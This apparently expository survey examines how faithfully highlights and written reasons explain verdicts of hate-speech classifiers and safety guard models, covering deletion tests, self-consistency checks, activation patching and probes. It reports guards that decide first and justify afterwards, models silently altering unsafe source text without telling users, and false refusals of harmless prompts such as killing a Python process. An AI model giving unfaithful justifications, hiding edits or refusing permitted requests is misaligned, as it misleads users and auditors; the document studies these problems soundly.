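Disagreement among annotators affects a highlight's plausibility score but not its faithfulness. If three moderators mark different words, no highlight can match all of them, so the plausibility score depends on whose marks the researchers chose. Faithfulness depends on the computation that produced the classifier's verdict, which is the same whichever moderator looks at the highlight.

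### Replacing words, and mentions of target groups

A single importance score also doesn't show whether a word is necessary or sufficient for a classifier's verdict. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "I hate women". Hate speech has to target a protected group, so "I hate oranges" does not count. In a good classifier, the word "women" should therefore be necessary for the verdict, but not sufficient, since most sentences that mention women are harmless. A score of 0.6 for "women" on a heat map could indicate either necessity or sufficiency.

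Balkır and colleagues estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency separately, using about 100 rewrites of the sentence per word. A language model fills each gap with a phrase of up to seven tokens, so the result usually reads naturally. For "I hate women", the rewrites include "I hate crying". A word's necessity is roughly how often the classifier's verdict changes when the word is replaced. Its sufficiency is roughly how often the verdict stays the same when the word is kept and others are replaced. (High sufficiency here means that the word is enough for the verdict, whereas ERASER's sufficiency score is low in that case.) Rewrites that isolate the word's effect get more weight.

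The gap-filling model was trained only on harmless text. A model trained on all kinds of posts might fill the gap after "Muslims are" with a slur. The classifier would then correctly label the result hateful, and "Muslims" would look sufficient for that label even though the slur had caused it.

They applied the method to six BERT classifiers, trained on hate or abuse labels from three datasets. The test sentences came from HateCheck, an earlier test set by Röttger and colleagues, in which the same templates appear with different groups. Balkır and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences, and then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. Three of the six classifiers gave these results:

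| Training data | Group | Sufficiency of the group's name | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate labels | women | 0.29 | 2% |
| | Muslims | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse labels | women | 0.43 | 31% |
| | Muslims | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate labels | women | 0.71 | 36% |
| | Muslims | 0.88 | 82% |

The first classifier flags most harmless sentences about Muslims and almost none about women. The sufficiency of "Muslims" in hateful sentences reveals this difference, which would not be apparent from the classifier's correct verdicts on those sentences alone.

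Low necessity pointed to a different fault, reacting to hostile language whatever its target. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both groups' names, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and it flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." The classifier trained on Vidgen's hate labels had necessity scores above 0.95 and flagged none of these complaints.

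SHAP is a widely used method that gives each word a single score by averaging its effect over many combinations of present and missing words. It could not separate these faults. It gave "Muslims" nearly the same score, 0.39 and 0.37, in two classifiers trained on abuse labels, even though one classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flagged 22%. The word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second.

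This is better evidence of faithfulness than a match with human highlights, because the explanation of one set of verdicts predicted errors on other sentences. But it covers only two groups and six classifiers of one type. It also shows how a classifier treats a word across many sentences, which doesn't fully explain to a user why a particular post was removed.

### A guard model that highlights words

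The guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* produces its own highlights. Its prompt classifier and word classifier share an encoder, but each has its own weights, and the prompt classifier does not receive the word labels. The design therefore does not guarantee that the highlighted words are the ones that led to the verdict.

The developers trained the word classifier on labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it about each prompt twice, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe, and told it to list the words responsible. They used its answers only if both gave the correct verdict despite the false premise in one of the questions, and kept only the words listed in both. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data".

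On one test set, AEGIS2.0, the guard's highlights reached an F1 of 79.6% against such labels, compared with 45.9% for SHAP and 31.7% for LIME. These scores measure plausibility. They do not show which highlights are more faithful, because the guard had learned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's choices, while SHAP and LIME used those choices only to set a cut-off.

The developers tested faithfulness separately by masking the one, two or three words that the word classifier was most confident about and running the prompt classifier again. For the 86-million-parameter version, trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, F1 on unsafe prompts fell from 86.5% to 66.7% with one word masked, 52.0% with two and 40.4% with three. They concluded that the highlights are faithful.

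A fall of that size is good evidence that the prompt classifier uses many of the highlighted words. But the developers did not mask the same number of random words as a control, so some of the fall may have occurred because masking any words damages a short prompt. They also did not test whether the highlighted words alone produce the verdict. "Hack" is an obvious word to highlight in a request about hacking, so GPT-4o-mini's own list of words might have passed the same test, even though GPT-4o-mini has no information about how this guard works.

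The results also varied between datasets. When the developers trained and tested the same version on WildGuardMix, another set of prompts, masking three words lowered F1 only from 87.1% to 77.0%. Most unsafe prompts were still classified as unsafe without their top three highlighted words. Either other words were enough for the verdict, as in the comment with two insults, or the word classifier highlighted the wrong words.

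A faithful highlight would help most with false alarms. On the harmless XSTest prompts, such as the one about killing a Python process, the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.6% to 40% depending on the guard's size and training data. The developers did not evaluate the highlights on XSTest because it has no word labels, but a masking test does not need them. Masking "kill" in the wrongly flagged prompts would have shown whether that word was responsible.

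### Deletion leaves unnatural text

Deleting "vermin" from "Immigrants are vermin" leaves "Immigrants are", a fragment people rarely post. The classifier's output may therefore fall because the input is unusual rather than because "vermin" is missing. Many researchers have raised this objection to deletion tests.

Hase and colleagues think the usual version of the objection is too weak. If deleting a word from the input of a particular trained model lowers its output, the deletion unambiguously caused the drop. They think the real problem is that the score partly reflects things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

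Their example is a BERT model trained to judge whether single words from a dictionary are positive or negative. The tester deletes the only word in the input by replacing it with a special mask token, which never appeared in this training. The model's output for that token therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Suppose two developers train this model on the same data with different random starts, and both versions give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the mask token gets 0.30 in one version and 0.70 in the other, the comprehensiveness score is 0.65 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The score mostly reflects how the model reacts to a meaningless token, though people expect it to reflect what the model learned about "awful".

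Hase and colleagues address this problem by including fragments in the training data. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. An older method, ROAR, deletes the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and retrains the model, but it can only evaluate large sets of explanations at once. With Hase and colleagues' method, researchers can still test the explanation of a single prediction.

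Only people who train the classifier can use the method, since an outside auditor cannot retrain a platform's system. The method could also make a hate-speech classifier worse. A copy of "Immigrants are vermin" with most of its words removed might contain only "Immigrants" and still be labeled "hateful". Enough copies like that could teach a classifier to make the same mistake as classifier B.

Balkır and colleagues' rewriting method avoids fragments without changing the classifier, but they report that the rewritten text gets worse as the number of gaps grows. When BERT fills the gaps, it restores the original word about half the time, which leaves the verdict unchanged and makes predictable words look unimportant. They used a more varied text generator for this reason.

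### Confident classifiers and harmless verdicts

The size of a score also depends on how confident the classifier is to begin with. Carton and colleagues propose to correct for this with the null difference, which is the fall in probability when the classifier receives an empty text:

- null difference = p(x) − p(empty text)
- normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness score / null difference
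- normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency score / null difference

After this correction, higher values are better for both measures. Normalising can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose deleting the highlighted words lowers one classifier's probability by 0.45 and another's by 0.36, while deleting the whole text lowers them by 0.90 and 0.40. The first explanation has the higher raw value, but the second has the higher normalised value, at 0.90 (0.36/0.40) compared with 0.50 (0.45/0.90).

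Mathew and colleagues did not normalise their scores, so BERT's high comprehensiveness on HateXplain may partly reflect its confidence. Normalisation does not remove every influence of the model. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) used normalised scores on sentiment and review data, and raised the scores of existing explanation methods just by training the classifier differently. Li, He and colleagues see this as a sign that more robust models are easier to explain faithfully, but it also means that a score measures the classifier and the explanation method together.

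The correction matters most when a classifier labels a text harmless. One of Carton and colleagues' examples is a friendly Wikipedia comment that ends with "have a good one". It contains no attack, so the annotators marked nothing. The classifier labels even an empty text as "no attack", so this empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency score of 0.03. After normalisation, its sufficiency is zero. Across the dataset, the rationales for comments without attacks were barely more informative than an empty text.

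When a classifier labels a text harmless, the verdict often doesn't depend on any particular word, and most researchers leave such verdicts out. Balkır and colleagues explain only verdicts that a text is hateful, because it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hate speech. They add that people ask for explanations mainly when something surprises them. But a verdict of harmless can also be surprising. A user who reports a threat will want to know why the classifier labelled it harmless, and there may be no word to highlight if the classifier failed to detect the threat.

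Some verdicts of "harmless" depend on a single word. In "How do I kill a Python process?", deleting "process" leaves a question about killing a snake, which a guard model might flag. A deletion test can find such words, which make an otherwise suspicious text harmless. The test is of little use on an ordinary comment about coffee, which has no such word.

### Words that are harmful only together

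No word in the comment "Go back where you came from" is hateful, but deleting almost any of them spoils the message. Suppose a classifier gives the comment a probability of 0.90, and deleting only "back" lowers this by 0.65, only "where" by 0.55, and only "came" by 0.60. These falls add up to 1.80, twice the original probability, so they cannot be the separate contributions of three words. A heat map presents them as separate contributions because it relies on the linearity assumption. The classifier gives "back" alone a probability of only 0.03, so the word has a very poor sufficiency score of 0.87, the fall from 0.90.

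This is the reverse of the comment with two insults, where each word had a good sufficiency score and a poor comprehensiveness score. Comparing the two scores can therefore show whether words replace or depend on each other, which neither score can show alone.

Carton and colleagues used a similar test, removing progressively more random words from human rationales and measuring how quickly the scores got worse. If the scores drop after one or two words are removed, the words in the rationale depend on each other, whereas if the scores hold up, some of the words are redundant. Rationales for personal attacks and for sentiment had more redundancy and less dependence than rationales for tasks that compare a document with a question or claim. Overdetermination is therefore probably the more common problem for open insults. Requests to a chatbot may be different, since whether "kill" is harmful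 depends on what comes after it.

### Conflict with adversarial tests

If deletion scores measure faithfulness well, other tests of faithfulness should mostly agree with them. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) compares them with a test based on adversarial examples, which are texts changed slightly to flip the classifier's label, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or altering a few letters. Manna and Sett reason that because the classifier gave the two texts different labels, it must have processed them differently, so a faithful explanation method should also rank their words differently. They measure the change in ranking from 0, for the same order, to 1, for the reverse order.

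On tweets labelled for hate speech, the two tests gave conflicting results for some methods. The Gradient method scores a word by how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent that word. For a BERT classifier, Gradient had a high comprehensiveness score of 0.78, but its ranking hardly changed (a distance of 0.16) when synonyms flipped the label. A variant that multiplies these responses by the numbers had a comprehensiveness score of only 0.21 and a distance of 0.73. LIME and SHAP did well on both tests.

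The classifiers for these tweets were poor. BERT was right 54% of the time on a two-label task, which is close to guessing. But the same two methods also swapped ranks on film reviews, where BERT was right 92% of the time, so poor classifiers do not explain the conflict.

The adversarial test also has a weakness, because a method that ranked words at random would get an average distance of about 0.5 and easily beat Gradient. Manna and Sett present the test as a way to reject unfaithful methods and do not claim that passing it proves faithfulness.

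The test is questionable even as a way to reject methods. Suppose someone changes "Immigrants are vermin" to "Immigrants are pests", and classifier A's probability of hatefulness drops from 0.95 to 0.25, which changes the label to "harmless". The last word may still have the largest effect on the output in both versions. A method that ranks words by the size of their effect would then put the last word first both times and fail the test. A method that ranks words by how much they support the chosen label would rank "vermin" first but "pests" last, because "pests" counts against "harmless", and it would pass. Both rankings could accurately describe what classifier A did.

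## Reasons that a model writes for its own safety verdict

A written reason such as "this request asks how to hurt someone" can be more specific than a highlight on "kill", which does not show what the model took the word to mean. Researchers call a written reason a self-explanation when it comes from the same model that gave the verdict. It may be the sentence a chat model adds to a refusal, the reason a guard model writes beside its label, or a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes before it reaches a verdict.

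*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted chat models' refusals by stated reason. About 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. Ethical reasons appeared in 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, while 92% of the older GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason. A difference this large probably reflects how each developer trained its model to phrase refusals more than how the models detect harm.

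### Why training favours plausible reasons

Agarwal and colleagues describe a tendency for training on human approval to favour plausible explanations. This tendency also affects safety training. Whoever writes the reasons in the training examples sees the request but does not know what would cause this model to refuse it, so the model learns which reasons suit which requests.

Guard models get similar training. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes the two training stages of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes a chain of thought before its labels. The guard first learns from reasoning that supports the correct label, then learns to prefer reasoning that ends in the correct label. Both stages train the reasoning and the label to agree, but neither tests whether the label came from the reasoning. The guard could therefore learn to label texts and to write supporting arguments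 as two separate skills.

The written reasons can still be true. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that a model might imitate people so well, in both classifying and explaining, that its explanations match its classifications even if it has no insight into its own workings.

A correct label can also come with a poor explanation. In one case from *TRACE*, a guard called Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, a model's reasoning and its response as unsafe, but its explanations missed the passages that the benchmark marks as evidence. This makes the explanations less plausible, but they could still be faithful if Octopus relied on other passages to reach its labels.

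### Before or after the verdict

Since a model writes one token at a time, a reason that a guard writes after "unsafe", or that a chat model writes after refusing, cannot have contributed to the decision. It can only report on that decision, and it is faithful only if it predicts how the verdict would change with the input. If a model says it refused the Python question because the question concerns killing, it should answer when the user asks how to "stop" a Python process, and should still refuse when the user replaces "Python" with "Java".

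Developers can train for this kind of prediction directly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model to explain which role-playing instructions would make it refuse, such as an instruction that the user works for a children's homework programme. But these instructions rarely turned an answer into a refusal, so the model never learned to predict that outcome.

A verdict can depend on reasoning written before it, but the reasoning is faithful only if the verdict does depend on it. Agarwal and colleagues describe two tests of this that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. In one, the tester cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for the answer immediately. In the other, the tester inserts a mistake into the reasoning. Suppose a guard writes that "kill" here means stopping a program, and labels the Python question safe. The tester changes the sentence to "kill here means ending a life"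 and lets the guard continue. If the label stays "safe", it did not depend on that sentence. Madsen and colleagues caution that a model may treat the inserted mistake as a typo, or react to it because the text is unusual.

Reasoning that fails these tests may still describe the grounds of the verdict correctly, but it is no better evidence of them than a reason written after the verdict. Passing the tests does not guarantee that the reasoning includes the real cause. For example, a guard might write "this comment compares people to vermin" whenever a comment mentions immigrants, then label the comment based on that sentence. The label would depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning would not show that the mention of immigrants triggered it.

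In an older experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues also describe, Turpin and colleagues found a similar result outside safety. A model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

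### Removing the words the model names

Madsen and colleagues tested self-explanations by checking them against the model's own later answers, a method called a self-consistency check. For a list of important words, it works as follows:

1. The model classifies a text. It may answer "unknown" if it cannot tell.
2. In a new conversation, the model lists the words without which nobody could classify the text.
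3. The tester replaces those words with the marker "REDACTED".
4. In another new conversation, the model classifies the redacted text. The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer do so.

The conversations are separate because a model that can see its own list might change its answer to match. Unlike the comprehensiveness score, this test does not need the model's probabilities, so outsiders can run it on a commercial chatbot. In a second version, the model rewrites the text to get the opposite label and passes if the label changes.

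The results are from 2024 and cover now-obsolete models tested on film reviews, reading questions and inferences between sentences. With the largest Llama 2 model, rewriting worked consistently only for film reviews, and word lists only for two of the other three tasks. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, was much better than the rest at naming the important words in film reviews. Changing the wording of the prompts made little difference. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. Their results show that success on one task does not guarantee success on another, but they don't measure how often a current guard model would pass.

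The check can also be too lenient. In one example, Llama 2 was asked to turn a hostile review of a film about Ned Kelly into a positive one with as few edits as possible, but it rewrote the whole review. The new version got a positive label, so the explanation counted as faithful, even though it doesn't show which of the original complaints had produced the negative label. A word list that covered most of the text would also pass. A stricter test would limit the number of words and compare the result with that of redacting the same number at random.

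Redaction tests have further problems when applied to safety verdicts. Suppose a guard flags "How do I kill a Python process?" and names "kill" as the reason. Many guards have only two labels, so after redacting the word, the tester must check whether the label changes to "safe" instead of "unknown". The guard might still label the prompt "unsafe" because of the gap itself. And if a comment contains two insults, a guard that names only one of them will fail the test even if it relied on that word.

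### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2023 that tests of this kind compare a model's outputs with each other without examining the computation. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria responded in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) with a measure based on activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

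Suppose a chat model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" with probability 0.90, but refuses "How do I start a Python process?" with probability 0.05. The tester runs the second prompt again. At one layer, the tester replaces the hidden state at "start" with the state that "kill" had at that layer in the first run. If the probability of refusal rises to 0.65, the effect of that state is 0.60:

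- effect = p(output after copying in one state) − p(output for the changed prompt)

The tester repeats this for every layer and every token from the changed word onwards, which produces a table of effects on the answer. A second table holds the effects of the same states on the probability of the explanation, averaged over its tokens. Yeo and colleagues' score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if the effects are in the same proportions and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose four states have effects of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on the refusal. If their effects on the explanation are 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 1. If they are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.38.

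Yeo and colleagues applied the measure to six versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 100 examples from each of three datasets. None of the datasets concerned safety. They also ran two older tests. CC-SHAP compares the words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, using SHAP. The other test inserts a word into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. These are the scores, multiplied by 100, for a task in which the model had to recognise illogical statements:

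| Gemma 2 version | Causal Faithfulness | CC-SHAP | Inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | −6 | 82 | 17 |
| 2B, chat | 44 | 98 | 28 |
| 9B | 24 | 47 | 23 |
| 9B, chat | 40 | 91 | 78 |
| 27B | 39 | 82 | 24 |
| 27B, chat | 51 | 76 | 81 |

The chat versions have higher Causal Faithfulness than the plain ones, but the tests give very different scores for the same model. The smallest plain model scores 82 on one test and −6 on another. Part of the discrepancy comes from the inserted-word test, which counts an explanation as faithful whenever the inserted word does not change the answer. This happened in 10% to 70% of cases for the chat models, and it shows only that their answers were stable.

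Yeo and colleagues prefer patching to SHAP because it works with natural sentences instead of fragments. They also report that patching ranked the words they had changed above the others in nearly 95% of cases, far more often than SHAP did. This is weaker evidence than it seems because patching restores the states those words had in the original run, which makes large effects there almost inevitable.

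A more basic limitation is that the measure does not account for what the explanation says. If the word "kill" drove both a refusal and the sentence "this request encourages cruelty to animals", the score would be high even if nothing about animals had affected the refusal. An accurate explanation could also score low, because writing a grammatical sentence uses internal states that the verdict did not depend on.

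Yeo and colleagues found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have higher Causal Faithfulness, but they urge caution because the sample was small. More capable models may do better on both measures, in which case the correlation would not show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one. The plausibility ratings are also doubtful. GPT-4o produced them partly by judging whether each explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which it had no way to determine.

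### "Human-aligned faithfulness" in toxicity explanations

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, examined the reasons that models write for toxicity verdicts. They define human-aligned faithfulness as how far an explanation follows the reasoning of a rational person under ideal conditions. They tested three Llama models and Ministral-8B on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. Each model first judged whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons. It then saw those reasons again and decided whether it needed more. Finally, it considered the reasons individually.

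For this last stage, Mothilal and colleagues set a different standard for each verdict. If a text is toxic, any one good reason should be enough, since a slur is toxic with or without a threat. If a text is harmless, every reason should be necessary, because without "it contains no threats", the text could still contain one. They computed the scores without human raters, using the model's confidence in its words and how similar the reasons were in meaning.

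The models gave relevant reasons, but their later answers often did not support them. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, upheld its original list of reasons for more than 90% of texts. Llama-3.1-8B rated its reasons sufficient for 40% to 60% of texts, yet added more at least 80% of the time. It averaged 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether a single reason was enough for a toxic verdict, and no other model averaged above 0.1. Some of these failures came from not following instructions, as the two weakest models often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

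Human-aligned faithfulness compares a model's explanation with an ideal person's. Mothilal and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility, which measures whether people find an explanation convincing, and from faithfulness, which compares the explanation with the model itself. The published version, *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, drops the word "faithfulness", and the new name fits the measurements better.

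A model that labels comments toxic because they mention immigrants could get a perfect score by giving sound, consistent arguments about the word "vermin" instead. Another model might call a comment toxic only when it contains enough mild insults. If it faithfully explained that no single insult was sufficient, it would lose marks under the standard for toxic verdicts.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithful" in a third sense, to describe a model that reports a source text accurately. Safety-trained models often changed unsafe content in such texts without telling the user, and prompting them to reason step by step made this worse because they produced more elaborate justifications. This is a fault in the output, whereas an unfaithful explanation can accompany a good verdict.

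### Guard models that reason before labelling

*ConsisGuard* (2026) notes that researchers still judge most reasoning guards by the accuracy of their labels. Na tested whether the reasoning improves that accuracy by training the same small Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 over three tasks was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it. With T5 as the base model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.02% to 72.97%.

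A guard that doesn't need reasoning might still use it when it is available, so Na made two further checks. First, he had the reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input. The majority verdict differed from the original on 5.08% of inputs. Second, he trained a probe on the hidden state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. He concluded that the guard decides first and then justifies its decision.

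The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the verdict is usually predictable before the reasoning begins. Suppose the guard writes ten different arguments about the Python question, all concluding that it concerns violence, and copies its label from the last sentence each time. Rewriting the reasoning would never change the label, even though the label depends on it completely. To rule this out, Na would have had to insert reasoning that argued for the opposite label. The probe has a similar weakness, because information present at the start may still reach the label through the written text. The 5% of inputs where the verdict did change may include the borderline cases that users are most likely to appeal.

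In general-purpose models, written reasoning seems to matter more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that it causally influences whether they refuse. *BEAVER* (2025) measured how often the answer contradicts the reasoning, using a program that calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer will break a rule. The study sampled 50 chains of thought from two reasoning models for each of 10 prompts per task. When the reasoning on a toxicity prompt ended in a decision to refuse, the program certified the answer as risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. For programming tasks, the reasoning contained secure code but the answer was certifiably risky in 22% and 49% of cases. These models' reasoning therefore predicts their refusals fairly well but is a poor guide to whether their code is secure.

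Some developers try to build guards whose verdicts follow from their written reasons. *ConsisGuard* argues that a guard's reasoning should rest on the safety policy and that its decision should then enforce that reasoning. If this works, the written reason becomes more faithful because the decision now depends on it, not because the guard has become better at describing itself.

*RealGuard* (2026) instead trains the guard to replace its written reasoning, one task at a time, with hidden states that it feeds back to itself. A separate decoder turns these states into an explanation on demand. The explanation is therefore decoded from the states that led to the labels, and its faithfulness depends on the decoder, which might write something convincing just by recognising the type of request. One could check this by altering the hidden states and seeing whether the label and the explanation change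 together.

### Are partly faithful reasons useful anyway?

Na reasonably grants that people can audit written reasoning, and that this has value even if the reasoning does not change the verdict. For example, when a model refuses the Python question and writes that it "concerns illegal or harmful activities", the user can see at once that the refusal is a mistake, whatever caused it.

Such a reason is less useful to an auditor or a developer, and it can make people trust the system more than they should. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations improved users' opinions of refusals, a benefit that does not depend on the explanations being true.

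Readers may not be able to correct for this themselves. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a university thesis, found almost no correlation (below 0.03) between participants' ratings of how faithful explanations were and its own measure of faithfulness. Participants' trust also barely fell when the classification was wrong. The finding about trust is more informative because the thesis's faithfulness measure appears to rest on agreement with words marked as the correct rationale, which is closer to plausibility.

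Partly faithful reasoning is most useful when testers have measured where they can rely on it, as *BEAVER* did for refusals and code. To save computation, Na suggests having a fast classifier assign the labels and adding a written reason only when someone asks for an audit. But the classifier would have no part in writing that reason, so the auditor would have no grounds for treating it as faithful.

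## What it means for harmful and harmless prompts to be separable inside a model

Researchers can easily measure whether harmful and harmless prompts produce separable hidden states, without relying on the model's written account of itself. Showing that this separation made the model refuse a request takes much more evidence.

### The definition and its usual measures

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can have all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, defined this with a weight vector w, which has one number per dimension, and a threshold t. Let w · x be the sum of the coordinates of point x, each multiplied by its weight. Harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable if some w and t satisfy both conditions:

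- w · x > t for the hidden state x of every harmful prompt
- w · x < t for the hidden state x of every harmless prompt

A linear probe has the same form, with −t as its constant. The invented probe with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 has w = (2, −1) and t = 1.

Under this definition, a single mislabelled prompt can make two sets inseparable. Researchers therefore usually report how close the sets are to being separable, which they commonly measure in three ways.

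Probe accuracy is the share of prompts that a trained probe classifies correctly. It depends on the kind of probe and does not show how wide the gap is between harmful and harmless prompts. Khatri and colleagues conclude that safety information in Llama-3.1-8B is "organized in linearly separable form", but their six-layer probe can draw curved boundaries, so its success does not show that a flat boundary would work as well.

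The distance between class means is simpler to compute because it requires only the average harmful and harmless states, but it does not measure how widely each group is spread. Groups whose means are 10 apart overlap heavily if their members typically lie 20 from their group's mean, while groups whose means are 1 apart do not overlap if every member lies within 0.1 of its group's mean. The distance also depends on scale, so multiplying every number in every hidden state by 100 would multiply the distance by 100 without moving any prompt across the boundary between the groups.

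A two-dimensional plot lets readers see the groups. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the states vary most, and the researcher plots the states along the first two. If the states have 4,096 dimensions, the plot leaves out the other 4,094 directions, so groups that overlap in it may still be separable in the full space. Another method, t-SNE, is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but the distances between its clusters mean little.

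None of these measures uses the model's output. If an engineer changed the layers after the measured one to make the model refuse every request, all three results would stay the same.

### Why separating a few hundred prompts is easy

Cover counted how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. In d dimensions, with C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the share of all possible labellings that are separable is:

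- 2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)] / 2ᴺ

A straight line in a plane can produce all 8 two-class labellings of three points. With four points at the corners of a square, it can produce 14 of the 16, failing only on the two that give each pair of opposite corners its own class. With six points, it can produce 32 of 64, or half.

The formula also gives the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 200 prompts and a model with 4,096 dimensions, this is the probability of getting at most 4,096 heads in 199 tosses, which is 1.

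| Number of prompts | Share of labellings that a flat boundary can produce |
|---|---|
| 200 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |

A researcher could label 200 prompts by tossing a coin and still find a boundary between their hidden states that classifies all of them correctly. This can fail, for example if two prompts have identical hidden states but different labels, but it usually works for 200 different prompts. Perfect separation of the prompts used to fit the boundary is therefore no evidence that the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

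Finding a flat boundary that separates the existing prompts also doesn't settle how to classify the next one. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the existing points put it in different classes. After 200 prompts, every new prompt in general position is ambiguous, because a flat boundary can produce every labelling of the 201 points.

Cover's analysis of new points assumes random labels and explicitly sets aside data that cluster by category. If the states of harmful prompts do cluster, a boundary fitted to some of them will also classify others correctly. Researchers can test this on prompts they did not use to train the probe, as Khatri and colleagues did. Their best result came from training on about 80,000 prompts. A probe trained on random labels would be right about half the time on new prompts, so Cover's count does not undermine their scores.

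### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Held-out accuracy can still be misleading, for example when a researcher reports the best of many results. The researcher can check for this by randomly shuffling the labels among the prompts and repeating the whole analysis. Suppose the analysis trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best held-out accuracy. With shuffled labels, a typical layer will score about 50%, but the best of the 32 may score 60% by luck, so a score of 62% with the real labels would be unimpressive.

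A different problem arises when the same items appear in the training and test data, because the probe can then memorise them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might get tag 7 wherever it appears. Nothing about grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

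| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one inner layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 inner units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence of what ELMo's hidden states contain. Accounting for selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

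*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends the same comparison but describes a control task only as random labels for the inputs. This description is too loose for prompts. If each prompt appears only once, a probe of any size will score about 50% on the control task, because it cannot have memorised the random labels of the test prompts. Selectivity then only restates the probe's accuracy on the real labels. A useful control for prompts needs to assign random labels by something that recurs, such as a topic or a sentence template.

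*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to test probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. The first control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control, with an average lead in AUROC of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

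A safety researcher could test whether a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts across cooking, medicine and computing relies only on topic. The researcher would shuffle the labels within each topic and train the probe again. A probe that relies only on topic would score about as well as before.

Control tasks have been criticised too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, because hidden states usually retain which word they belong to, which makes random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove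 that the real property is missing.

### Networks with random weights

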